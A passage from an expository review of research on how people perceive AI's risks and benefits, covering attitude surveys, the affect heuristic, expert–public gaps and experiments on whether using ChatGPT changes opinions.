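The link with threat is less certain than the link with opportunity. It shrank to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant once Lu and colleagues also adjusted for what employees had thought of AI in March. However, employees' sense of threat had barely changed between March and May, leaving little change to analyze. All the answers were self-reported. The influence may also run both ways, since people who were already learning more in April saw slightly more opportunity in May.

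### Four kinds of student

Song and colleagues searched for typical combinations of views among 379 first-year business students at a university in China. The students completed three questionnaires, two weeks apart, in April and May 2026. The first asked about their skills and circumstances, the second about AI, and the third about their careers.

The questionnaire measured how human-like, adaptable and good AI seemed to students, how anxious they were about keeping up with it, how far they saw it as a threat to their careers, and how confident they were of using it creatively. The researchers then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups. In the table, "career preparation" means activities such as setting goals, building skills and making contacts, and the figure is each group's average on a scale from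 1 to 5.

| Group | Share of students | AI's perceived abilities | Confidence in using AI creatively | Anxiety and career threat | Career preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Empowerment | 19.2% | High | High | Lowest | 3.91 |
| Anxious Acceptance | 37.5% | Average or slightly above | Average | Fairly high | 3.69 |
| Low-Perception Detached | 37.2% | Low | Low | Fairly low | 3.41 |
| High-Perception High-Vigilance | 6.1% | Very high | High | Highest | 4.22 |

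The vigilant students in the last row come closest to ambivalence. They thought AI highly capable, felt able to use it well and were the most worried about it. They also prepared the most actively for their careers, clearly ahead of two of the other groups, though their lead over the Positive Empowerment group was not statistically significant. The detached students were not very worried, yet they prepared the least. A single question about whether AI is good or bad might well put the vigilant and detached students together in the middle, even though they differed the most in career preparation.

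This result is suggestive, but only 23 students were vigilant. The number of groups was also partly a matter of judgment, because one common statistical criterion favoured seven. Students who think AI is capable may not see it as an opportunity, and may fear it for that reason. Confidence in using AI is better evidence of a hopeful view.

A more mundane explanation is that people use rating scales differently. The vigilant students scored high on all six measures of AI and on career preparation, while the detached students scored low on everything. Some of the vigilant students may tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. Song and colleagues removed people who gave long runs of identical answers, but that wouldn't catch someone who alternates between 4 and 5.

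Even if the groups are real, worry may not have motivated anyone to prepare. Students with a clear picture of their future working selves were more likely to be in the vigilant group. Ambitious students may both follow AI news more closely and work harder on their careers.

### Feeling in control, and feeling that effort pays

Dutton and Jackson's definition of a threat suggests that how threatened people feel, even when they also see an opportunity, should depend heavily on their sense of control. Liang and Du (2026) tested the role of control in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, a survey of 548 Chinese humanities and social science students.

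They asked students how much control they had over AI-related changes and whether the effort of adapting to AI would lead to better results or a better career. They measured control with reverse-scored statements such as "Many AI-related changes affecting my learning and future career are beyond my control", and threat with statements such as the claim that AI may reduce the student's future job opportunities.

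Students who felt more in control saw less threat, but the link was weak. With the other factors held constant, a student one standard deviation higher on control scored only 0.14 lower on threat, while a student one standard deviation higher on the belief that the effort would not pay off scored 0.34 higher. Adding control to the model raised the share of differences in threat it explained from 41.9% to just 42.9%. Being overloaded with work had the strongest overall link with threat, at 0.49.

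This would make sense for the administrator. A training course might convince him that he can master the assistant, but at fifty-eight he could still doubt that anyone would pay him for the skill.

The comparison may slightly understate the role of control. A student who expects AI skills to bring no career benefit is already pessimistic about her career, so her answer overlaps with the statements about threat. Liang and Du wrote the questions about effort and reward themselves, and they recruited students through teachers, student groups and friends of friends. Because they asked everything in one questionnaire, students who already felt threatened may have concluded that they lacked control. The survey also measured threat but not opportunity, so it can't show whether students with more control saw more to gain.

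### How a question can create camps

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 15 see only opportunity in AI, 30 see only threat, 40 see both and 15 see neither. Three pollsters visit on the same day, and nobody changes their mind between visits.

The first pollster offers a choice of "opportunity", "threat" or "both equally", and the 55 people without a one-sided view all pick "both equally". The second offers only "opportunity" and "threat", so those 55 people have to choose one. Suppose 22 say "opportunity" and 33 say "threat". The third asks two separate questions: "Do you see an opportunity?" and "Do you see a threat?"

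| Form of question | Opportunity | Threat | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers, including a middle one | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Forced choice | 37 | 63 | not offered |
| Two separate questions | 55 | 70 | not needed |

From these results, one newspaper could report that most people are in the middle, another that the town has split into two camps, and a third that a majority sees an opportunity in AI. Only the last pollster's figures show that some people see both an opportunity and a threat, because 55% and 70% add up to more than 100%.

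Real surveys show a similar pattern. Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He included only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls of volunteers who sign up online can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a randomly recruited panel.

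| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% were positive |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More people were negative than positive |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally, 9% were more excited |
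| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% said "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

More people were negative than positive in every survey, however the question was worded, but the wording affected the size of the gap. In Pew's survey, concerned Americans outnumber excited ones by more than five to one. In Quinnipiac's, those who expect more harm than good outnumber those who expect more good than harm by only about 1.6 to one.

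Nearly all of that difference is in the positive share, which was 9% in Pew's survey and 34% in Quinnipiac's. The negative shares were 52% and 55%. Perhaps many people who see more good than harm in AI still feel concerned enough to choose a middle answer when they can. But Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, so the middle answer may not be the only reason. A proper test would randomly split one sample and ask both halves the same question, offering the middle answer to only one half.

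### What the trend in concern can and can't show

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021. That year, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited, 45% felt both equally and 18% were more excited. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

Pew changed its wording after the first survey. In 2021, as Roser notes, it gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", with recognising speech and pictures as examples. Later surveys asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording probably explains little of the rise in concern, because the 2022 results, from just before the sharp rise, were close to those for 2021. In 2022, 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 46% were equally concerned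 and excited, and 15% were more excited than concerned.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that Americans now see less opportunity in AI, because Pew's question measures which feeling is stronger. If someone's excitement and concern were both 7 out of 10 in 2022, and a year later only her concern had risen to 8, she would move from "equally" to "more concerned". The published figures would count her in the same group as someone who has lost all hope in AI. Separate ratings of excitement and concern would show the difference.

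### Ambivalent, indifferent or unsure

The 37% who told Pew in 2026 that they were equally concerned and excited may include people who feel a lot of both and people who feel very little of either. Some may not know what they feel and choose "equally" because it is the easiest answer to give without thinking.

Pew Research Center separated some of these people in another question, which asked how AI will affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In 2026, 10% said it would not make much difference and 14% were not sure. If the survey had offered only a middle answer, the two groups might have looked like a single block of 24%, even though only the first had made a forecast.

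Uncertainty therefore needs an answer of its own. To tell ambivalence from indifference, researchers can ask people to rate their positive and negative feelings separately and then combine the two ratings. A common way to do this is the Griffin index:

ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

P is the positive rating, N is the negative rating, and |P − N| is the gap between them. The score is high when both ratings are strong and similar. If the illustrator gives 8 out of 10 for hope and 7 for worry, her score is the average, 7.5, minus the gap, 1, which is 6.5. A colleague who rates both at 1 scores 1. An enthusiast who gives 9 for hope and 1 for worry has an average of 5 and a gap of 8, so he scores −3.

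The illustrator and her indifferent colleague might both choose "equally" in a survey, but they may react differently to later events. She has strong reasons for both excitement and concern, so she might answer "excited" after the assistant saves her a tedious afternoon and "concerned" after she sees another imitation of her work, while her colleague might care little about either event.

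## How feeling shapes judgments of risk and benefit

The illustrator at the textbook publisher has high hopes for AI and serious worries about it. That combination should be fairly rare if people usually rely on the affect heuristic, the shortcut of judging risk and benefit by a quick feeling. Someone with a good feeling about AI would judge it useful and safe, and someone with a bad feeling would judge it useless and dangerous. Researchers have found this pattern for many hazards, from food preservatives to nuclear power, and more recently for AI, but it is harder to show that feelings cause it.

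### From an image to a judgment

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) starts from mental images, including words, sounds and ideas as well as pictures. Over a lifetime, people attach good or bad feelings to these images. To measure the feelings, researchers ask people for the first few things that a word brings to mind, then have them rate each one from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). One person gave San Diego a total of 10, after thinking of good beaches and a zoo among other things, and gave Denver a total of 1, after thinking of its busy airport and busy streets. In one study, such totals predicted where people went on holiday over the next 18 months. The method would also suit first associations with AI. The illustrator, for example, could rate her machine-made picture −2.

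The feeling comes quickly, often before any reasoning. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people see a handsome house or an ugly house, not just a house. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Winkielman and others flashed a smiling or frowning face for 1/250 of a second, too briefly for anyone to recognise it. Winkielman's team then showed an ideograph, a written symbol that stands for an idea, for two seconds. People liked the ideographs better after a smile, and they can't have reasoned their way to that preference because they didn't know they had seen a face.

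People use their feelings about AI to judge how risky it is. A proper assessment would involve listing the possible harms and estimating how likely each one is, and it is much easier to notice whether AI feels good or bad. Judging the benefits is just as hard, so people use the same feeling for that too. A good feeling therefore raises their estimate of the benefits and lowers their estimate of the risks, and a bad feeling does the reverse.

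People tend to judge useful things as safer, but Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that real risks and benefits tend to go together. A very useful activity may be risky or safe, but governments would probably ban one that was risky and useless. Among the activities that remain, the riskier ones should be more useful on average. Some uses of AI are both useful and risky. For example, a program that imitates voices well can give a patient back the voice she has lost, but it can also help a fraudster pose as her.

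### The classic experiments

In surveys going back to the 1970s, people have rated smoking, alcoholic drinks and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that this pattern held under two different measures. It also found that people who liked an activity overall tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high.

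However, their study could not rule out an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. Someone asked how risky X-rays are may subtract the benefits before answering, and so give a "net" risk. If people also subtract the risks when they rate benefits, the two ratings will move in opposite directions.

Finucane and colleagues tested the two explanations by giving some people less time to think. They asked 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, on a 7-point scale. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer flashed a warning and beeped until they answered. Time pressure should weaken the pattern if it came from careful subtraction and strengthen it if it came from a quick feeling.

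The researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit separately for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their extreme ratings strongly influenced the correlations. The average was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is borderline, since chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in that direction about 5% of the time.

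They also compared students with one another on each technology. Among students under time pressure, those who considered a technology more beneficial tended to consider it less risky, with an average correlation of −0.37. Among students without time pressure, the average was −0.12. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it. Correlations from groups of 28 and 26 students are imprecise, but the inverse relation was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

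Even the unhurried students answered quickly, averaging about 5.5 seconds for each risk rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the hurried ones. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a technology after thinking about it at length.

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues had just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Each student read only that the risk was high, that the risk was low, that the benefit was high, or that the benefit was low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and its federal inspectors, but did not discuss benefits. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale, and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

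Individual responses varied a lot around the averages. Only half of the texts shifted a student's judgment of risk or benefit in the intended direction. In those cases, the other judgment moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. When the other judgment did change, it was therefore about twice as likely to move in the predicted direction as in the opposite one.

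Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment in two studies large enough to detect the effect reliably, and again found a strong inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. But people who read that a technology had little benefit did not come to see it as riskier, so that part of the original finding did not replicate. There was a sign of this in the original results, where the only two exceptions among 12 comparisons both involved low-benefit texts. If the same is true of AI, people who find a chatbot useless won't necessarily start to fear it.

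### 71 statements about AI

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 adults who resembled the German population in age, gender and education. Each person read a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from improving people's health to destroying humanity. They rated each statement's risk, benefit and overall value, from negative to positive. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

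Average risk was 35, average benefit −5 and average value −20. These figures depend heavily on the list of statements, which included crime, warfare and surveillance, so they are a poor measure of what Germans think of AI in general. The relations between the ratings are more informative. Across the 71 statements, uses of AI that people rated as riskier tended to get lower ratings for benefit (a correlation of −0.52) and value (−0.80), while those rated as more beneficial tended to get higher ratings for value (+0.90).

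Some statements broke the pattern. People rated self-driving cars as both risky (36) and useful (22). They rated AI that creates valuable art as the second least risky of the 71 possibilities and the second least useful.

A correlation across statements does not show whether the same pattern holds within one person. Suppose the illustrator and the administrator each rate two uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 6.

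| | Medical diagnosis: risk | Medical diagnosis: benefit | Surveillance: risk | Surveillance: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Administrator | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the two people's judgments are averaged, the riskier use is also the less beneficial one. But the illustrator thought the uses differed only in risk, and the administrator thought they differed only in benefit.

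The choice of statements can also create an inverse relation between risk and benefit, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. If a list includes only things that stand out as risky or useful, anything on it that isn't risky has to be useful, so the two qualities will appear inversely related. AI that sorts holiday photos is neither very risky nor very useful, so it is unlikely to be included. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

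Comparing people avoids this problem, since each person rated items drawn at random from the same list. Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and found that those who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. This is a strong relation, but perceived risk still leaves about 59% of the variation in perceived benefit unexplained, so people like the illustrator can depart from this pattern.

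This result shows that people who are more pessimistic about AI's risks are also more pessimistic about its benefits, but even it doesn't show how one person judges different uses. Someone might still consider facial recognition both riskier and more useful than machine translation. To check, researchers would need to correlate each person's own ratings, as Finucane and colleagues did with their students.

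The German result also looks quite different from the near-zero correlation between opportunity and threat among the Chinese employees Lu and colleagues surveyed. This is probably because the Germans rated the risk and benefit of the same development, while the employees rated AI's benefits in general and the threat to their own jobs.

### Experts and volunteers

If people rely on a general feeling when they know little about a subject, AI experts should separate risks from benefits more than other people do. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. In a smaller study, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China, recruited through personal networks. The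 last column of the table gives the correlation between people's average ratings of risk and benefit.

| Group | People | Risk | Benefit | Value | Risk–benefit correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public | 1,100 | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 | −0.64 |
| AI experts | 119 | 19.3 | 15.3 | −4.0 | −0.30 |
| German volunteers | 52 | 18.4 | 7.1 | −11.9 | −0.34 |
| Chinese volunteers | 60 | 3.5 | 21.5 | 19.7 | −0.50 |

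Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and the correlation between their risk and benefit ratings was less than half as strong. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in predicting experts' overall verdicts, and about twice as much in predicting the public's. Both groups thought it risky for AI to destroy many jobs (46 for experts, 49 for the public), but experts rated that outcome as slightly useful (13), while the public rated it as slightly useless (−14).

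Ganzach found a similar contrast among financial analysts, according to Slovic and colleagues. The analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by their overall impression, and expected the ones they thought were good to combine high returns with low risk. For familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk.

Something other than expertise may explain the weaker link among the AI experts, however. Their median age was 36.5, against 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 were men. People who work on AI also have professional reasons to believe in its benefits. The German volunteers in the smaller study were not chosen for their knowledge of AI, yet their correlation of −0.34 was close to that of the experts. Most of the volunteers were graduates and their median age was 25, so youth or education might explain the weaker link in both groups. Their correlation is imprecise, though,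 because there were only 52 of them.

The Chinese volunteers viewed AI much more favourably than the German ones. How much risk and benefit they saw explained only part of the difference. Brauner and colleagues' model predicted that the Chinese volunteers would judge a development slightly positively, and the Germans slightly negatively, when its risk and benefit were both neutral. A general good or bad feeling about AI could account for this, but the researchers suggest that trust in government may play a part. The samples can't represent either country. Most of the Chinese volunteers were women, and only about eleven Germans rated each statement on average.

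### Predicting risk from free associations

The affect heuristic begins with an image, so what a word brings to mind should help predict how risky people consider it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) tested this in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They used the Basel Risk Norms, their ratings of 1,004 possible risks, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. For these norms, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the items were.

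They took the associations from the Small World of Words, a project in which volunteers have given millions of responses to more than 12,000 cue words. They turned the responses for each word into an embedding, a list of numbers like the ones Cheng and colleagues made from metaphors. They then trained a statistical model on some of the risks to find which associations go with high ratings, and used it to predict the ratings of the rest.

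Associations explained 74.9% of the differences in average perceived risk. Answers to nine questions about each risk, such as how fatal it is and how much dread it causes, explained 81.8%. Together they explained 91.0%. Hussain and colleagues also found that a word's emotional qualities, such as how pleasant or frightening it is, were more closely related to perceived risk (an average correlation of 0.40, ignoring the sign) than how common or concrete the word is (about 0.25).

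These results convincingly link associations to perceived risk, but an association can carry knowledge as well as feeling. Someone who thinks of "death" on hearing "avalanche" may be frightened, well informed or both. The figures are also averages over many people, so they can't show that individual people with more negative associations see more risk. AI was only one of the 1,004 items, and the researchers finished collecting the ratings in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

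### Are some people just more anxious?

Some people are more anxious than others about almost everything, so their view of AI might reflect their temperament more than AI itself. Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

In the large German survey, Brauner and colleagues found no significant correlation between openness and how much risk, benefit or value people saw in AI. A survey of 1,100 people would probably have detected a correlation of 0.1, so any real link is likely to be small. General confidence in one's own abilities made no significant difference either.

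Age and readiness for AI mattered more. Older people saw somewhat more risk (a correlation of 0.20) and less benefit (−0.18). People who felt ready to understand and use AI saw more benefit (0.27) and less risk (−0.18). Even so, age, gender, and readiness for AI and for technology in general together explained only about 6% of the differences in perceived risk and 10% in perceived benefit.

Neuroticism seems more relevant than openness. A 2022 study by Sindermann and others, which Brauner and colleagues cite, linked neuroticism to fear of AI among both Chinese and German participants, although the links between the Big Five and views of AI were weak overall. Findings on agreeableness conflict, so it doesn't help much to explain why people disagree about AI. Schepman and Rodway found that agreeable people were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks, but in a Turkish study by Kaya and others, agreeable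 people had less favourable attitudes to AI.

Researchers also measure "AI anxiety", which is worry about AI itself, for example about having to learn to use it. In the Turkish study, people who were more anxious about learning to use AI viewed it less favourably. This explains little, because AI anxiety and perceived threat overlap. For example, Lu and colleagues' statement about AI taking one's job would fit equally well in a questionnaire about AI anxiety. Trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious whatever the subject, would explain more, because a person can have it before ever hearing of AI.

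Different bad feelings may also have different effects. In 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that fearful people are pessimistic about risks because they feel uncertain and not in control, while angry people are more optimistic because they feel certain and in control. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025) describes a repeat of three of their experiments, this time with 780 Americans. The results supported the theory for optimism about risks in general and about positive or ambiguous events, but not for optimism about negative events or for willingness to take risks.

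The experiments were about people's general emotional tendencies, not AI. If the theory also applies to AI, a fearful administrator and an angry one might both dislike the new assistant, but the angry one would be more confident about his future.

### Feeling, belief or sensible inference?

Good reasoning can also produce an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Many of AI's risks are failures to deliver its benefits. A diagnostic system that misses tumours is both less useful and more dangerous, so anyone who doubts its accuracy should expect less benefit and more risk. The same reasoning could account for why, in Yu and colleagues' experiment, an explanation of a sales forecast made people see more challenge and less threat.

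Readers of the text about nuclear power may also have inferred that a government that keeps inspectors at every plant presumably thinks the electricity is worth the trouble. The effect of time pressure is evidence against slow, careful subtraction, but hurried people can still make quick inferences or give two matching answers to save effort. Finucane and colleagues accept that their experiments do not rule out such strategies.

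Slovic and colleagues describe a survey of British toxicologists whose results are harder to explain by inference. The toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would start to worry. At such doses, one would expect them to rate all the risks as low and about equal. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated worse, and the median correlation between the two ratings was −0.50. Some may have distrusted the safety limits for particular chemicals, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did.

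Feelings can also follow from beliefs. The administrator's dislike of the assistant, for example, came from his judgment, at least at first. The studies by Brauner and colleagues can't show whether the feelings or the beliefs came first, because people gave all their ratings in one survey and nobody measured their feelings separately. The rating of "value" is an overall verdict, which people could have reached by weighing risk and benefit.

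However, a feeling can outlast the belief that produced it. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sherman and others taught people the meanings of Chinese characters, half of them pleasant, such as "beauty", and half unpleasant, such as "disease". When people later chose between pairs of characters, they preferred the ones with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. The researchers then told them that the characters actually had neutral meanings, such as "desk" and "linen". People learned the new meanings but kept their old preferences. Similarly, someone who came to dislike AI because of a story might still dislike it after learning that the story was false.

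Researchers could test how far this applies to AI by repeating the Oregon experiment with texts about AI and measuring people's feelings about it before the second set of ratings. The case for the affect heuristic would be much stronger if people who read only about AI's benefits also came to see less risk, and if this happened mainly among those whose feelings had improved.

### When feelings are a good guide

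A judgment based on feeling can be right. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the front of the brain who could still reason well but no longer connect feelings with the consequences of their actions. In one experiment, summarised by Slovic and colleagues, people won or lost money by drawing cards from four decks. Some decks offered large wins but occasional catastrophic losses. Healthy people learned to avoid those decks, but the patients kept drawing from them and lost a lot of money. Damasio concluded that feelings make decisions quicker and more accurate.

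The illustrator's sinking feeling may be just as useful, because it comes from the machine-made picture, which is relevant evidence about her trade. The experts' lower estimate of risk also doesn't prove that the public is too afraid. Experts know more about how AI works, but they may have less to lose from it, and their knowledge doesn't determine how much a lost job should count.

Strong feelings are a less reliable guide to probability. Slovic and colleagues note that people feel much the same about winning a lottery whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. Someone who imagines AI curing her mother's illness may think as little about the odds as someone who imagines it taking his job.

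## Whether using AI makes people see it more favourably

People whose first impression of AI came from a film or a headline might feel differently after using a chatbot for a week. Some technology experts expect this to happen on a large scale because they think people come to accept a technology that works well by getting used to it.

In surveys, people who use AI generally view it more favourably than people who don't. In Cheng and colleagues' study of metaphors, use of AI tools was the strongest single predictor of trust. But people who already like AI are also more likely to try it, so the surveys don't show whether using it changes anyone's mind.

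### The gap between users and non-users

In August 2024, Pew asked Americans what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years, with five answers from very positive to very negative. Rafe and Das (2026) reanalysed the survey (4,538 respondents) in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*. People who used generative AI expected its effect to be more positive than people who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race, education, income, region, political ideology and whether people lived in a metropolitan area.

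Rafe and Das measured the gap with an ordered logit model, a statistical method for answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. The model works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. It assumes that being a user multiplies the odds of a more positive answer by the same factor, wherever one draws the line between more and less positive answers. The coefficient for use was 0.539 in absolute size, and it is the natural logarithm of that factor, so the factor itself is:

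e^0.539 ≈ 1.71

Suppose 20% of non-users with a certain background expect AI to have a positive effect. Their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 0.43 for users with the same background, or 30% (0.43/1.43). That percentage is one and a half times the non-users' figure, although the odds are 1.7 times as high. The gap between users and non-users is slightly larger than the one between men and women in the same model, where women were more negative (coefficient 0.472). Rafe and Das did not weight the answers to match the American population, so the figures describe the people surveyed better than they describe the country.

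Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, found a similar gap among 960 American adults. Most non-users had a negative opinion of generative AI's capabilities and its impact. Users were overwhelmingly positive about both, and those who used it more had more favourable opinions. However, only 6.5% of the sample, about 62 people, were non-users. The researchers recruited people through Prolific for a survey with "Generative AI" in its title, which probably put off people who avoid the subject.

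Users and non-users also differed in the faults they mentioned. Participants read a short scenario about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, and some were then asked to describe what might go wrong. Of these answers, 27% mentioned made-up facts and 28% mentioned poor output, such as robotic-sounding text. Few people mentioned companies training AI on data they had no right to use. Non-users did so more often than users, and one non-user objected that generative AI "is built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism".

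Users can see a made-up fact on the screen but not the training data, so using AI may teach them about its errors without teaching them how companies built it. The non-user's complaint also suggests a simpler reason for the gap, which is that some people avoid AI because they already dislike it. If the illustrator at the textbook publisher had refused to use the assistant because a machine had copied her style, a survey would have recorded her as a non-user with a negative view.

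### Which comes first

Researchers call this a selection effect, a difference between groups that exists because different people joined them, not because membership changed anyone. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite college, shows how hard it is to rule out. Students described in their own words what had influenced their use of AI, and a program scored the tone of each answer from its positive and negative words. Between 69% and 85% of students with negative answers used AI for academic work, depending on how negative the answers were, compared with 87% to 100% of those with positive answers.

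These figures could mean that students who like AI choose to use it, or that using AI makes students like it. The second explanation is possible because many students had used AI for months before they wrote their answers.

A third factor could also make people both use AI and like it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was linked to whether they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, how much they trusted science, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Someone who trusts science and welcomes new inventions will probably try a chatbot early and worry little about AI, but might have worried just as little without trying one.

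The gap in attitudes between users and non-users can also grow when people stop using AI. If everyone who has a bad experience with a chatbot gives it up, the remaining users will be the satisfied ones, even though nobody has come to like AI more.

Adjusting for age, education and income solves only part of the problem, because Pew did not record what people thought of AI before they first used it. Rafe and Das accept that their result fits either explanation.

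The publisher could find out more by picking half of its staff at random to work with the assistant for a month, while the other half carry on as before, and then asking everyone what they think of AI. Random selection would prevent enthusiasm for AI from affecting who used it. Researchers have run several experiments like this, though with much shorter periods of use.

### Three tasks with or without ChatGPT

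*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports such an experiment, carried out in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults of working age who all had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex text. The survey took about 28 minutes, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus.

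In the study by Haslberger and colleagues, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that people like them would benefit from AI and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. On average, they were neither more nor less likely to expect to lose their jobs within five years. These results contradicted the researchers' preregistered predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid of losing their jobs.

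People in the ChatGPT group may have found it so useful that they did not see it as a competitor, or so unimpressive that it did not worry them. Haslberger and colleagues favour the first explanation because the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful. The group also became more supportive of government help for workers, which the researchers attribute to judgments about effects on society as a whole, known as sociotropic judgments.

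The average for job loss stayed the same despite some movement in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage of people who, in answer to one question, thought they were likely to lose their job for lack of technological skill, for example to someone better with new technology.

| Group | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13 | 7 |
| Men | 8 | 10 |
| People with a degree | 11 | 8 |
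| People without a degree | 6 | 14 |

The rise among people without a degree was statistically significant, but the fall among graduates was not. Few people in any group were worried, so these differences rest on small numbers and need to be confirmed in a larger sample. Still, they suggest that the same half-hour can reassure some people about their jobs and unsettle others.

Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so it can't show how using AI would affect people who refuse to use it. But only 30% of the participants used ChatGPT at least once a week, 23% never used it, and the results were similar when the researchers left out the frequent users. A more serious limitation is that people gave their opinions straight after the tasks, so any improvement in their view of AI may have lasted only a few days.

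### Excitement and concern that wore off

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did check whether the effects lasted. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email, and earned more for better work. Between the two tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT and learned they could use it on the second. So that both groups had to sign up for something, the other half signed up for a document editor, which hardly any of them went on to use.

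Of the people offered ChatGPT, 80% used it. Access to it cut the average time by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%, and people enjoyed the task more. They also became both more excited and more concerned about AI's future effects on their occupation. Their overall optimism rose slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations.

One experience could have both effects. Most people handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. A marketer who does that learns that she can finish her work early and that her employer may not need her to write press releases.

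Two weeks later, the effects on excitement, concern and optimism were no longer measurable, and they were still absent after two months. But the effect on use lasted. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the other group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%.

This is weaker evidence against an effect of use than it may seem, because the groups differed by only 15 percentage points in how many people used ChatGPT. If regular use raised optimism by half a standard deviation, which would be a sizeable effect, the groups' average optimism would differ by only 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075 standard deviations. Fewer than 400 people answered the two-month survey, and a sample that size would usually miss such a small difference.

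Both positive and negative feelings about AI may also weaken with longer use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people who answered the same questions three times over more than a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17, so the balance between the two hardly changed.

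Perhaps AI had become ordinary to them. There was no comparison group, so something other than using AI may have caused the change, though a run of bad news about AI would be unlikely to have made people less negative. Few studies have followed the same people for so long, but *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) interviewed Chinese painters every year.

### Experiments with newer tools

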